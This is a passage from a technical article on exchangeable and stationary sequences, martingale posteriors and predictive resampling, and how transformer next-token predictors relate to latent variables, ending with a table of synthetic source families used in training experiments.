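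The two draws cannot be the start of a longer exchangeable sequence of reds and blacks either. Among any three draws in two colours, at least two must match, and in an exchangeable sequence each of the three pairs is equally likely to match. The first two draws would therefore match with probability at least one third, but they never match.

In every mixture of independent draws, seeing a symbol never lowers the probability of seeing it again, as Leonetti (2016), in *Finite partially exchangeable laws are signed mixtures of product laws*, shows. Text can easily break this rule. A shopping list seldom names an item twice, and a teacher who spreads the correct answers in a test evenly over A, B, C and D makes another A less likely with each A. Suppose a predictor gives two labels, 0 and 1, equal probability at first and then repeats the first label with probability 0.4. The texts 00 and 11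 have probability 0.2 each, and 01 and 10 have 0.3 each, so the two labels are exchangeable. For two binary symbols, Leonetti's test for a mixture is

$$p(01)^2\le p(00)\,p(11),$$

and here 0.09 is more than 0.04. Similar inequalities settle the matter for three symbols. For longer binary texts the test requires two matrices, computed from the law, to have no negative eigenvalues.

### How close a finite text comes to a mixture

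In *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), Diaconis and Freedman bounded the error. Take an exchangeable sequence of $n$ symbols and look only at its first $k$. The distance between two laws is twice the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, so it runs from 0 to 2. If the alphabet has $c$ symbols, the distance from the first $k$ symbols to the closest mixture of independent draws is at most

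$$\frac{2ck}{n},$$

and for any alphabet, even an infinite one, it is at most

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{n}.$$

For the two balls, $k=n=2$ and the bound for any alphabet is 1. This is exact. A mixture of coins gives matching draws a probability of at least one half, the bag gives them probability zero, and doubling the difference gives 1. (Gavalakis and colleagues print this bound with $2n$ in the denominator, which the two balls rule out on a scale from 0 to 2.)

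The proof approximates draws without replacement by draws with replacement, as in the proof of de Finetti's theorem, but the bag holds only $n$ balls. The mixing measure is the probability distribution of the symbol frequencies in all $n$ symbols. When $k$ is much smaller than $n$, these frequencies, which are the latent variable, mostly describe text that has yet to appear.

For ten coin tosses out of a thousand, the bound $2ck/n$ is 2 × 2 × 10/1000 = 0.04, so the probability of any event about the ten tosses differs by at most 0.02 between the true law and the closest mixture. The same formula is useless for text. For the first 100 tokens of an exchangeable text of 100,000 tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000, it gives 200, although the distance is never more than 2. The bound $k(k-1)/n$ gives 0.099 for the same text. The bound $2ck/n$ is the smaller of the two only when $k$ exceeds $2c+1$,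 which for this vocabulary means more than 200,000 tokens.

A text can come close to this limit. Suppose it uses each of the 100,000 tokens exactly once, in random order. The text is exactly exchangeable, and its first 100 tokens contain no repeats. If we draw 100 tokens independently and uniformly from the same vocabulary, we get a repeat with probability 0.048, so the distance is at least 0.096. Any less even distribution produces repeats more often, so no mixture comes closer. A thousand uniform independent draws contain a repeat more than 99% of the time, so for the first thousand tokens the distance is almost 2, its maximum.

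Evidence of exchangeability in texts of length $n$ therefore supports a mixture only for openings much shorter than $\sqrt n$, unless the alphabet is small. To bring the first thousand tokens within a distance of 0.1 of a mixture, we would need exchangeability over about ten million tokens. For ten worked examples in a prompt, we would need exchangeability over 900 examples if each example is a unit and the number of possible examples is practically unlimited, but 400 are enough if we look only at binary labels. De Finetti's theorem holds exactly for a predictor that stays exchangeable however long the prompt becomes.

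### Negative weights and bags

Every finite exchangeable law is still a mixture of independent draws if we allow negative weights. For the two balls, take a fair coin with weight 2, a coin that always gives red with weight −½, and a coin that always gives black with weight −½. The weights add up to 1. The fair coin contributes 2 × ¼ = ½ to each of the four possible outcomes, and the other two coins cancel the ½ on red–red and on black–black.

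Bayes' rule still gives correct forecasts. After a red, the weight of the fair coin is (2 × ½)/½ = 2, and that of the all-red coin is −½/½ = −1. The probability of another red is 2 × ½ − 1 × 1 = 0, as it should be. But a coin cannot be picked with probability −½, and weights of 2 and −1 are not a belief state, so the formula does not describe how a hidden variable could have produced the text.

Leonetti attributes the result for exchangeable sequences to Kerns and Székely and extends it to sequences whose positions fall into groups fixed in advance, with order irrelevant within each group. Leonetti calls these sequences partially exchangeable. For example, the questions and answers in a strictly alternating interview could form two such groups. The rows of a successor array, however, are not groups of this kind, because the text determines which positions belong to which row.

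We can keep the mixture weights nonnegative by using bags as components instead of coins. Di Cecco notes that every finite exchangeable or Markov exchangeable law is a unique mixture of such components. For a Markov exchangeable law, we draw a first symbol and a complete set of transition counts, then choose with equal probability among the strings that fit them. If we draw the first symbol and counts of 00101, the text is either 00101 or 01001. The latent stays fixed and has a genuine probability distribution, but it is a set of counts for the finished text. A reader who knows these counts predicts each token from what remains after subtracting the counts of the text so far.

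The Markov theorem also has a finite form, which assumes stationarity instead of recurrence because recurrence is defined only for infinite sequences. Zaman proves that in a stationary, Markov exchangeable sequence of $n$ symbols, any $k < n$ consecutive symbols are nearly a mixture of Markov chains, with the error measured by the same kind of distance. Stationarity excludes the article whose sections always run from abstract to results, because its first label is always A and its later labels are not.

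### Texts that are only stationary

Suppose the text's only symmetry is stationarity, so reordering the text may change its probability. In an endless run of a stationary source, the share of positions where a given block of symbols starts approaches a limit. For the lamp whose reports are right with probability 0.8, the block 11 starts at 32% of positions in practically every run. For the drawer with the 0.2 coin and the 0.8 coin, it starts at 4% of positions in half the runs and at 64% in the rest.

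A source is *ergodic* if almost all its runs have the same limiting frequency for every block. By the ergodic decomposition theorem, set out in *Learning the ergodic decomposition* (Al-Najjar and Shmaya, 2014), every stationary law is a mixture of ergodic sources with a unique mixing measure. The limiting block frequencies of a run identify its ergodic component. De Finetti's theorem is a special case, as *Exchangeable Random Sequences* points out, because independent draws from one distribution form an ergodic source.

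An HMM is ergodic if its hidden chain can get from every state to every other and starts from its long-run distribution. If its law were a mixture of two different stationary laws, they would give different probabilities to some block, and the average share of positions at which that block starts would differ between their runs. But all runs of the HMM have the same long-run shares, so the two laws must be identical. The mixing measure therefore puts all its weight on one component, within which the lamp goes on and off, and the HMM has no static latent whose components are stationary.

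Al-Najjar and Shmaya give an example that separates the two kinds of hidden variable. The economy is either good or bad and stays the same from one period to the next with probability $p$, and an observer sees its true state with probability $q$. With $p=0.9$ and $q=0.8$ this is the lamp example. If the observer doesn't know $p$ and $q$, the ergodic components are labelled by the possible pairs $(p,q)$, not by the state of the economy. The observer can learn the pair ever more accurately but must estimate the state again in every period.

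The theorem gives much less information about a component than de Finetti's. A component of an exchangeable law is a list of symbol probabilities, whereas an ergodic component can be any source with stable frequencies, including one with an elaborate grammar. *Bayesian inference for stationary data on finite state spaces* (2017) treats the mixing measure as the prior for stationary data, but has to find a manageable subset of the ergodic sources before it can use that prior.

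Stationarity does strengthen one test from de Finetti's setting, which checks whether forecasts ignore the order of past symbols. Passing this test does not guarantee exchangeability in general, but the earlier counterexample, whose forecast changes after the first position, is not stationary. According to *Exchangeable Processes*, a stationary process is exchangeable if its forecasts depend on the past only through the symbol frequencies.

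An observer who knows only the mixture can learn to forecast almost as well as one who also knows the component. Al-Najjar and Shmaya prove that the gap between their next-symbol probabilities tends to zero, except at positions that make up a vanishing share of the sequence. They also give a stationary process for which these exceptions never stop. The result applies only to the near future. An observer with a uniform prior over a coin's bias will eventually forecast the next toss well, but will always give probability zero to the event that the long-run frequency is exactly the true bias.

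### Documents that begin and end

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, use the fact that in a stationary process the average uncertainty about the next token cannot rise as the context gets longer. Documents are not stationary, so this uncertainty can rise. For example, if every letter in a collection opens with "Dear", there is no uncertainty about the first token but a good deal about the second.

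We could instead join all the documents into one stream and start reading at a random point. If the documents are independent and have a finite average length, the stream can be stationary, but it then has a single ergodic component, because every infinite run contains recipes and court judgments in the same proportions. Genre is then a hidden state that can change at each document boundary. Riechers and colleagues, by contrast, treat training text as coming from many ergodic components, which differ in language, genre, author and attitude. Each separate text stays in one component, so its genre is a static latent variable.

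We could also keep documents separate and follow each one with an endless row of end markers. According to *Exchangeable Random Sequences*, the ergodic decomposition still applies, because it extends to *asymptotically mean-stationary* processes. In these, the probability of a block, averaged over more and more starting positions, settles to a limit, however unusual the opening. But if a document is certain to end, the share of every word tends to zero, and the only ergodic component is a sequence made up entirely of end markers. The limit therefore contains no information about the document's topic, even though the topic shaped every sentence.

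Ergodic components can therefore describe documents only approximately, over stretches long enough to show which source is producing the text and short enough to stay within one document. How long this takes depends on how the sources differ. In one of Riechers and colleagues' examples, one source writes about Mr. Dursley and the other about Mr. Wonka, so the first surname identifies the source. Sources that share a vocabulary may still differ in which sequences they allow, and a reader can then rule one out when a sequence it forbids appears. If they differ only in probabilities, the evidence accumulates gradually and never becomes conclusive. A reader needs nearly 6,000 tosses on average to reach odds of a hundred to one that a coin has bias 0.52 rather than being fair. Two sources that differ this little are distinct components, but few documents are long enough for a reader to tell them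 apart.

### Choosing among mixtures

A law without any symmetry still has many mixture representations, ranging from a single component, the law itself, to one component for each complete sequence. Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1999), in *Bayesian Representation of Stochastic Processes under Learning*, propose two conditions that single out a natural representation between these extremes.

The components must be *learnable*. Compare one observer who knows only the law with another who also knows which component $\theta$ is in play. As both watch the sequence, their forecasts must come together:

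$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})-P_\theta(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})\to0$$

in almost every run of the component. The components must also be *sufficient for prediction*, which means that for someone who knows the component, the past is no help in forecasting events far in the future. Learnability prevents the components from being too fine, and sufficiency prevents them from being too coarse.

An earlier version of the article, *Patterns, Types, and Bayesian Learning* (1997), applies both conditions to a coin whose bias is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1:

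| Components | Learnable | Sufficient for prediction |
|---|---|---|
| one component, the whole law | yes | no |
| two components, bias below ½ and bias above ½ | yes | no |
| one component for each bias | yes | yes |
| one component for each endless sequence | no | yes |

Counting heads can improve the long-range forecasts of someone who knows only that the bias is above one half, but not of someone who knows the exact bias. The last row fails because an observer of the tosses never comes to forecast like someone who knows the whole sequence in advance.

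Observations can narrow down the component without making it learnable. If the data are tosses of a fair coin and each infinite sequence is a component, ten tosses leave only one of the 1,024 possible ten-toss beginnings. With more tosses the posterior converges on the true sequence, but the forecast for the next toss is still one half. Al-Najjar and Shmaya use this kind of example to distinguish learning a parameter from learning to predict. An increasingly concentrated belief state therefore does not by itself show that a latent helps with prediction.

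For the lamp, the two conditions leave a single component. If the lamp is on now, the probability that it is on $n$ reports later is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\times0.8^n$, which is 0.506 after 20 reports, so knowing the present state barely changes distant forecasts. No mixture of Markov chains can produce the process that emits three 0s and then only 1s. That process is also a single component, since a reader who knows its law has nothing more to learn.

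The conditions can also identify a static latent that the ergodic decomposition misses. For example, suppose a source repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit from a random starting point. All its runs have the same block frequencies, so it is ergodic and has a single ergodic component. That component is not sufficient for prediction, because a reader who has located the current position in the pattern can tell whether the three-millionth symbol will be a random bit. Suppose we instead split the law into three components, one for each starting point. A reader can work out the component from the tokens, and once it is known, the past gives no further help with prediction. The starting point is therefore a static latent, even though the position in the pattern changes with every token. The ergodic decomposition cannot separate the three components because none of them is stationary.

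Jackson and colleagues prove that a representation with both properties exists if the law is *asymptotically mixing*. Roughly, this means that once an observer has seen enough of the sequence, seeing a further short stretch barely changes forecasts of the distant future. Every mixture of Markov chains meets this condition. The components correspond to facts about a sequence that stay the same when finitely many symbols change, such as the long-run share of 1s or the positions of the random bits in the repeating pattern.

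Some laws have no such representation. Jackson and colleagues describe a process with infinitely many coins, each with its own independently drawn bias, and a fixed timetable that determines which coin to toss when and keeps bringing new coins into use. An observer needs all the biases to forecast as well as possible, but can never learn them all in advance. A very long novel that keeps introducing characters with their own habits of speech would pose the same difficulty, since a reader who knows every past chapter still doesn't know how the next new character will talk. Al-Najjar and Shmaya show that the theorem doesn't cover all stationary laws either.

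The representation is unique only in its forecasts of the distant future. Suppose the first toss uses a coin with bias 2/3 or 1/3, chosen with equal probability, and every later toss uses a fair coin. Splitting the law by the choice of first coin and leaving it whole both meet the two conditions, and Jackson and colleagues count them as equivalent. This makes sense for an endless sequence, but a text of a few hundred tokens has no distant future, and a latent that affects only the first page may matter more to prediction than anything permanent.

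### Predictive states

One construction avoids the choice between mixtures and applies to every law. Put two pasts $w$ and $w'$ in the same group if they imply the same probabilities for everything that can follow:

$$p(v\mid w)=p(v\mid w')\quad\text{for every continuation }v.$$

The groups are the law's *predictive states*, which Shalizi and Crutchfield call causal states in *Computational Mechanics*. Riechers and colleagues define these states for pasts of any length, including the empty one, so they also apply to finite texts.

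| Source | What determines the predictive state |
|---|---|
| a fair coin | nothing, since there is only one state |
| a Markov chain with a known table | the last symbol |
| the drawer with a 0.2 coin and a 0.8 coin | the number of 1s minus the number of 0s |
| a coin with a uniformly drawn bias | the number of 1s and the number of 0s |
| the lamp | the probability that the lamp will be on at the next report |

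The pasts 1 and 110 are in the same predictive state for the drawer, because both make the 0.8 coin four times as likely as the other coin. They are in different states for the coin with the uniformly drawn bias, because the probability that the next toss is 1 is 2/3 after 1 and 3/5 after 110.

The definition compares whole futures because two pasts can give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after it, as in the repeating pattern.

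*Optimal Causal Inference* (2007) explains that predictive states are unique and are the smallest summary of the past that loses no information about the future. Any other summary that predicts equally well must distinguish any two pasts that the predictive states distinguish. The current predictive state and the next token determine the next predictive state, so a reader can update the summary without rereading the text.

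Given an HMM for the law, two pasts that lead to the same belief state are also in the same predictive state. The converse can fail if the HMM contains irrelevant detail. For a fair coin tossed with alternating hands, a reader who tracks the hand changes belief state with every toss, but there is only one predictive state.

A predictive state, like a belief state, summarizes the past and is not a static latent, so its uniqueness doesn't settle whether anything in the source is fixed. Predictive states do limit what a description has to track. After 20 tosses there are 1,048,576 possible pasts, but the drawer has only 21 predictive states. If every past leads to different predictions, there are as many predictive states as pasts, and a complete summary of a text has to preserve the whole text.

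A trained network comes close to this extreme if we apply the definition exactly, because its probabilities after two different pasts rarely agree to the last digit. Riechers and colleagues note that pasts with nearby belief states in an HMM must lead to similar predictions for the future. We can therefore group pasts whose predictions are close, but the number of states then depends on how much difference we allow.

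## Predictive Bayes and martingale posteriors

The theorems on exchangeable and Markov exchangeable sequences derive a latent from a symmetry of the law. *Predictive Bayes*, a branch of statistics, starts instead from a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation after any past. The latent is whatever the rule's own output converges to in the long run, so nobody has to write down a prior. This suits next-token predictors, because a trained network supplies only such a rule, and it also suits statisticians who design their own rules. Agnoletto, Rigon and Dunson (2026), in *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares*, point out that, outside a few well-known cases, it is hard to build a forecasting rule whose law is exchangeable. It is easier to build one whose forecasts converge.

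### A forecast that stays put on average

Take Pólya's urn, which starts with one red and one black ball and gains a ball of the drawn colour after every draw. After a first red, the next draw is red with probability 2/3. The draw after that depends on what happens in between. Another red would raise the probability of red to 3/4, and a black would lower it to 1/2. On average it is

$$\frac23\cdot\frac34+\frac13\cdot\frac12=\frac23.$$

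The forecast is certain to change at the next draw, but the expected change is zero. A quantity that behaves like this is a *martingale*. For a predictor, the *martingale property* is that every next-symbol probability is a martingale. After any past $x_{1:n}$ and for any symbol $a$,

$$\sum_x p(x\mid x_{1:n})\,p(a\mid x_{1:n},x)=p(a\mid x_{1:n}).$$

The left side is the probability, given the past, that the symbol after next is $a$. The next two symbols therefore have the same conditional distribution, and applying the equation repeatedly extends this to all later symbols. Berti, Pratelli and Rigo (2004), in *Limit theorems for a class of identically distributed random variables*, call a sequence *conditionally identically distributed* (c.i.d.) if, at every point, all future observations have the same distribution given the past. Exchangeable sequences are c.i.d. because swapping the next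 two positions leaves the law unchanged.

The lamp's reports, which are right with probability 0.8, are not c.i.d. After one report of 1, the next report is 1 with probability 0.64 and the one after that with probability 0.62. For later reports, the probability keeps falling towards 0.5, because the lamp may switch in the meantime.

A c.i.d. sequence need not be exchangeable. Berti and colleagues give the example of an urn that gains a different number of balls at each draw. Suppose it starts with one ball of each colour and gains one ball of the drawn colour after the first draw and two after the second. Then

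$$\text{red, black, red: }\ \frac12\cdot\frac13\cdot\frac25=\frac1{15},\qquad\text{black, red, red: }\ \frac12\cdot\frac13\cdot\frac35=\frac1{10}.$$

The forecast is a martingale even though the order of the draws matters. If an urn holds $T$ balls, a share $s$ of them red, and gains $d$ balls of the colour drawn next, the expected new share of red is $(sT+ds)/(T+d)=s$. This holds for any $d$ that doesn't depend on the colour drawn. If an urn with one red and one black ball gained two balls after a red draw but one after a black, the probability of red would go from 1/2 to 3/4 or 1/3. These average 13/24, so the forecast would drift towards red.

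In the urn that gains one ball and then two, the second draw counts for twice as much as the first. The lamp's forecasts also depend most on the latest evidence, but they drift back towards 0.5, while the urn's forecasts have no tendency to move in either direction. A predictor can therefore give extra weight to recent tokens without tracking something that changes.

Berti and colleagues cite Olav Kallenberg's result that a sequence is exchangeable if and only if it is both stationary and c.i.d. The lamp is stationary, so it fails to be exchangeable only because it is not c.i.d. The urn with changing additions is c.i.d. but not stationary, because its first and second draws are both red with probability 1/3, while its second and third draws are both red with probability 11/30.

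### Where the forecasts settle

A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must converge. If a forecast kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6 forever, a gambler could make an unlimited profit from fair bets by repeatedly buying at 0.4 and selling at 0.6. Berti and colleagues use this convergence result to prove that, in a c.i.d. sequence, the forecast for each symbol converges, and that the share of that symbol in the sequence converges to the same limit.

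They also prove that c.i.d. sequences are *asymptotically exchangeable*, meaning that as the past gets longer, the law of future observations approaches that of independent draws from the limiting distribution. De Finetti's description therefore becomes accurate late in the sequence, though it may be badly wrong at the start.

Suppose the urn doubles in size at every draw, gaining two balls, then four, then eight. Each draw then replaces the probability of red with the average of its old value and the result (1 for red, 0 for black). The probability is 0.75 after a first red and 0.375 after red and then black. Because each draw moves it halfway to 0 or 1, it can converge only to one of those values. Half of all runs end in an unbroken string of reds and the other half in an unbroken string of blacks.

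The long-run share of red is a kind of latent here, since it is 0 or 1 and varies from run to run. But someone who knew that a run would end in reds could give only a 0.75 probability to the first draw being red. By contrast, a coin whose long-run share of heads is 1 is certain to land heads on the first toss. The latent in a c.i.d. sequence determines how the sequence ends, but may be only loosely related to how it begins.

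A c.i.d. sequence can even have a hidden variable that changes at every step. In one of Berti and colleagues' examples, with suitable numbers, a hidden level starts at zero and takes random steps with variances 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each observation is the current level plus fresh noise with the same variance as the latest step. From any point, later observations include more steps but less noise, and the two effects cancel exactly, so all future observations have the same distribution around the present level. The level keeps moving with no preferred direction, but it converges to the long-run average of the observations.

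### Generating the future to find the latent

Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, argue that uncertainty about a parameter comes from missing observations. Someone who had seen an endless run of tosses would know the coin's bias exactly. Someone who has seen ten tosses can therefore express what remains uncertain by filling in the missing ones. Their method, *predictive resampling*, works with any rule that forecasts the next observation:

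1. Start with the observed sequence $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and the forecast for the next symbol.
2. Draw a symbol from the forecast, add it to the sequence and update the forecast. Continue until the sequence has length $N$, where $N$ is much larger than $n$.
3. Compute the quantity of interest, such as the share of 1s, from the whole sequence.
4. Return to the observed sequence and repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

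The collected values approximate the *martingale posterior*, which is the distribution of the quantity when the continuation is infinitely long. Each repetition keeps the observed data fixed and varies only the continuation.

After one red draw from the urn that gains one ball per draw, the long-run share $\theta$ of red draws has density $2\theta$ between 0 and 1. This is also the posterior for a coin's bias after one head, starting from a uniform prior. In three quarters of the simulated futures, more than half of the draws are red.

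Fong and colleagues tested the method on a case with a known answer. They drew ten observations from a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1, and used a standard normal prior for the mean, which gives a posterior centred on 1.84 with variance 1/11. They simulated many futures of 1,000 further observations each, and the distribution of the final estimates was very close to the posterior. This agrees with Joseph Doob's 1949 theorem that, as data accumulate, the posterior mean is a martingale that converges to the parameter. We can therefore sample from a posterior either by drawing a parameter directly or by simulating future observations from the posterior predictive and computing the parameter at the end.

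The simplest rule picks each new observation at random from those already in the sequence. This gives the *Bayesian bootstrap*, which Donald Rubin introduced in 1981. After the tosses 1, 1, 0, the rule gives the long-run share of 1s a mean of 2/3. The rule cannot produce a symbol that it has not yet seen, so after 1, 1, 1 it gives probability one to a share of 1, which is a serious weakness with only three observations.

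Fong and colleagues define the quantity in step 3 as the value that minimises an average loss over the whole sequence. It can be a mean, a median or the coefficients of a fitted line, and it doesn't have to be a parameter of any model. For a text, it could be the share of sentences that are questions.

### When the limit exists and when it is a Bayesian posterior

Fong and colleagues require that the forecasts converge to a random distribution as the simulated future grows, and that the average of that limit over all futures equal the present forecast. Because the simulated data come from the forecast itself, they should add no information, and the second condition ensures this. Any predictor whose continuation is conditionally identically distributed (c.i.d.) meets both conditions.

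The first condition can also hold when the martingale property fails. If the forecast drifts at each step, but the drifts shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, the forecast still converges. This is the idea behind the *almost c.i.d.* sequences that Battiston and Cappello study in *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025). The average of the limit may then differ from the present forecast by the sum of the drifts.

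If the predictor's law is exchangeable, the martingale posterior coincides with the ordinary posterior over de Finetti's latent. A c.i.d. law that is not exchangeable still gives a distribution over limits before any data, which Agnoletto and colleagues call an implicit prior, and another after the data. But we cannot get the second from the first by applying Bayes' rule to independent draws. In the doubling urn, the implicit prior gives probability one half to "all red" and one half to "all black". After a single red, Bayes' rule for independent draws would make "all red" certain, while the martingale posterior gives it probability 0.75.

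Predictive resampling can fail even with an exact Bayesian predictor if the simulated future doesn't contain enough information about the parameter. Sun and Fong (2026), in *On the design distribution for predictive Bayesian regression*, simulated a regression with 400 coefficients and only 100 observations. When the inputs for the simulated future were copies of the 100 observed ones, the result differed from the true posterior. Many different sets of coefficients give the same predictions for those 100 inputs, so no amount of such data could distinguish them. When the inputs varied in all directions, predictive resampling recovered the posterior with either of the two input distributions tested. For the same reason, simulated data cannot determine the row of a transition table for a symbol that never appears.

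### Pretrained predictors

TabPFN is a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. It is trained on synthetic tables, each generated by a randomly chosen statistical model, so that it learns to approximate a posterior predictive. Given the completed rows of a new table and the inputs of one more row, it outputs a distribution for the missing entry without retraining. *TabMGP*, by Ng, Fong and colleagues (2026), uses TabPFN as the forecasting rule for a martingale posterior. To generate a row, they copy the inputs of a randomly chosen earlier row and draw the missing entry from TabPFN's forecast. After several hundred new rows, they fit a simple linear or logistic model to the enlarged table, record its coefficients, and start again from the original data.

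TabPFN's forecasts do not depend on the order of the rows, but order-free forecasts are not enough for exchangeability. Nagler and Rügamer found that TabPFN lacks the martingale property, which every exchangeable predictor has. Their remedy is to take only the first forecast from TabPFN and to continue with a different updating rule that satisfies the property exactly. Ng and colleagues keep TabPFN throughout, although their own checks suggest that it also departs from the almost c.i.d. condition. They argue that these conditions are sufficient for a limit but not necessary, and rely on three checks instead:

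- the estimated coefficients should stop drifting away from their starting values as the table grows;
- a 95% region should contain the true coefficients about 95% of the time;
- the martingale posterior should get narrower as the amount of real data increases.

In most of their 30 test problems, 11 synthetic and 19 based on real data, the estimates settled within 500 generated rows, and the rest settled within 1,000. They took 100 samples from each problem and counted how often the 95% region contained the true coefficients. TabPFN's region contained them in at least 90% of the samples for 26 problems. For the other four, all classification problems, it contained them in 78% to 87% of the samples. In the seven synthetic linear problems, which had only 20 rows of data, the Bayesian bootstrap's region contained them in 46% to 66% of the samples. TabPFN's region contained them in at least 99%,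 so it was wider than a 95% region should be.

These results are good evidence that the method is useful for tables like those tested, but weaker evidence that a limit exists, because an estimate that is steady for 1,000 rows may still change later. The coverage check also requires the true coefficients, which an analyst with a single real table doesn't have.

Ng and colleagues doubt that large language models would work as well in this role. Their forecasts change with the order of the rows, and they are trained to predict text, not to give a calibrated posterior predictive for tables. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, test the martingale property on language models, using data whose order carries no information.

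### The martingale property in text

Fong and colleagues develop their method for independent draws from an unknown source. Later work has extended it to time series, according to *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026). Text is closer to a time series, and we should not expect the martingale property to hold for it in its raw form.

Consider a Markov chain on 0 and 1 that stays in its present state with probability 0.9, and suppose we know this and the chain is now in state 0. The next symbol is 1 with probability 0.1. The symbol after that is 1 with probability

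$$0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.18,$$

and the one after that with probability 0.244. The next-token probability of a 1 therefore drifts upwards, although this predictor is perfect and has nothing to learn. The same happens with words. A good predictor gives "the" a high probability after "of" and almost none after "the", so its probability for "the" goes up and down with the grammar of the sentence. If we ignored the grammar, we would wrongly conclude from these movements that the predictor was not Bayesian.

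Predictive resampling still gives the right answer for this chain. The predicted probability of a 1 keeps jumping between 0.1 and 0.9 and never converges, but the share of 1s approaches one half in every simulated future. The martingale posterior for that share puts all its weight on one half, as it should when the transition probabilities are known.

In a mixture of recurrent Markov chains, the martingale property holds along the successors of each symbol. When the text arrives at symbol $i$, the probability that $j$ comes next is the expected value of the entry $P_{ij}$ in the hidden transition table, given the text so far. Because $P_{ij}$ is fixed and the predictor keeps its earlier evidence, the expected forecast at any later visit to $i$ equals the current forecast. Fortini and Petrone prove that the forecasts at successive visits converge to $P_{ij}$.

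The drawer with two transition tables, in which each symbol repeats with probability 0.9 or 0.1, illustrates the property. At a starting 0, the probability that another 0 follows is 0.5. If a 0 follows, the forecast for the same entry rises to 0.82. If a 1 follows, its expected value falls to 0.18. Transitions before the next visit to 0 may provide more evidence about which table is in use, but the forecast at that visit is still 0.18 on average. The two cases are equally likely, and the average of 0.82 and 0.18 is 0.5. After 0001, the first table has probability 0.9. If we generate many long continuations of this sequence, symbols repeat about 90% of the time in nine tenths of the runs and about 10% of the time in the rest.

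The average must include every continuation, however long the symbol takes to return. If we stopped each text after two symbols, only 00 would contain a second visit to 0, and the forecast there is 0.82, not 0.5. A test on real documents has to account for this, because the documents in which a word reappears soon are not a random sample.

The lamp also fails the successor-wise test. After two reports of 1, the probability that another 1 follows is 0.70, but the next time 1 is reported, the forecast that another 1 follows is on average 0.68. The two 1s suggest that the lamp is on now, and that information goes out of date while we wait. So drift along successors can, in principle, distinguish a changing hidden state from an unknown but fixed transition table.

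*On a notion of partially conditionally identically distributed sequences* (2016) weakens partial exchangeability as c.i.d. weakens exchangeability. Its condition applies to several sequences that advance in parallel, and requires each sequence's future values to be identically distributed given the past of all the sequences and the present values of the others. The rows of a successor array do not advance in parallel, because the text determines which row receives the next entry.

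### A martingale that every predictor has

The probability of a fixed future event is a martingale for every next-token predictor. In the known chain, for example, the symbol two steps ahead is a 1 with probability 0.18. This probability falls to 0.1 if the next symbol is 0 and rises to 0.9 if it is 1, so its average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. This is the law of total probability, and it also holds for events such as "this text will mention a murder".

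The next-token probability of "the" is about position 10 when the text has nine tokens and position 11 when it has ten. The martingale property requires these probabilities to agree on average, which is a substantive condition on the law. By contrast, the probabilities of a fixed event form a martingale under any law, so checking this doesn't test a predictor whose own law supplies both the probabilities and the continuations. The check can fail if we obtain the probabilities in some other way. For example, we could ask a language model how likely a murder is and compare the answer with how often a murder occurs in the stories it goes on to write.

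### A latent of the predictor's own continuation

Convergence theorems for c.i.d. sequences apply to sequences that the predictor itself generates. Suppose we give the doubling urn's rule the tosses of a fair coin instead of its own draws. Its forecast for a 1 is above one half after every 1 and below one half after every 0, so it never converges. If we stop after a thousand tosses and use the rule to generate continuations, each one eventually contains only 1s or only 0s. So the martingale posterior gives probability zero to the coin's true long-run share of one half, even though the rule has the martingale property exactly. *Bagged Martingale Posteriors* (2026) notes more generally that the forecasting rule may differ from the distribution that generated the data. We can therefore tell whether a latent of the predictor matches anything in the source only by comparing it with the source.

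The martingale posterior also depends on the length of the simulated future. For example, the lamp switches with probability 0.001 at each step, and each report is right with probability 0.8. In most continuations of 100 reports, the share of 1s is close to 0.2 or 0.8, so the reports look like tosses of a coin of unknown bias. In continuations of a million reports, the share is almost always close to 0.5, and the apparent latent disappears. A language model with a limited context and only positive probabilities has the same token frequencies in almost every infinite run, so its martingale posterior for those frequencies has no spread.

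For texts of limited length, Fong and colleagues' finite version of the martingale posterior is more useful. They note that if the whole population has $N$ members, simulating up to $N$ gives the distribution of the true target rather than an approximation. For example, if a report will run to 2,000 tokens and 500 already exist, we can generate the remaining 1,500 many times and record a feature such as the main language of each finished text. This gives the exact distribution of the main language under the predictor's law, up to sampling error, without requiring symmetry or a limit. Treating that language as a hidden cause of the first 500 tokens is a further claim, which needs de Finetti's theorem or its Markov counterpart.

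## Transformers trained on sources with known latents

Nobody knows the true source of ordinary text, so nobody can check a language model's latent against it. Researchers can make this check by training a network on sequences from a source they built, because they then know the latent behind every sequence. They can often also calculate the best possible forecast after every token.

Feder and Urbanke measure how close transformers come to that forecast. Their reference is the posterior predictive of the source family, which they call informed Bayes. It has the family and the prior built in, but not the parameters of the sequence at hand. A predictor's *loss* on a token is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to that token, in bits. Write $Q_B$ for informed Bayes and $Q$ for any other predictor. On sequences from the training family, $Q$ loses on average

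$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_x Q_B(x\mid x_{1:t})\,\log_2\frac{Q_B(x\mid x_{1:t})}{Q(x\mid x_{1:t})}\right]$$

bits more on token $t+1$ than informed Bayes does. This *gap* is zero only if the two predictors agree after every past that can occur. After a single 1 from the drawer with the 0.2 coin and the 0.8 coin, the right forecast for another 1 is 0.68, and a network that gives 0.60 has a gap of about 0.02 bits. *Regret* is the loss above that of a predictor that has the true parameters. Even informed Bayes has some regret, because it has to infer the latent from the tokens.

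### Six families of sources

In all six families the latent stays fixed for the whole sequence.

| Source | Same for every sequence | Drawn afresh for each sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | the prior over biases | the bias |
| Pairs, known code | the code that turns 8 × 8 pairs into 64 tokens | two transition tables, one for each part of the pair |
| Pairs, hidden code | the number of values of each part (2 and 8) | the code and the two tables |
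| Uniform base | the prior over rows | a transition table with 64 rows |
| Shared base | the way rows come from a base distribution | the base distribution and the 64 rows |
| Pooled | the three families with 64 tokens | the family and its parameters |

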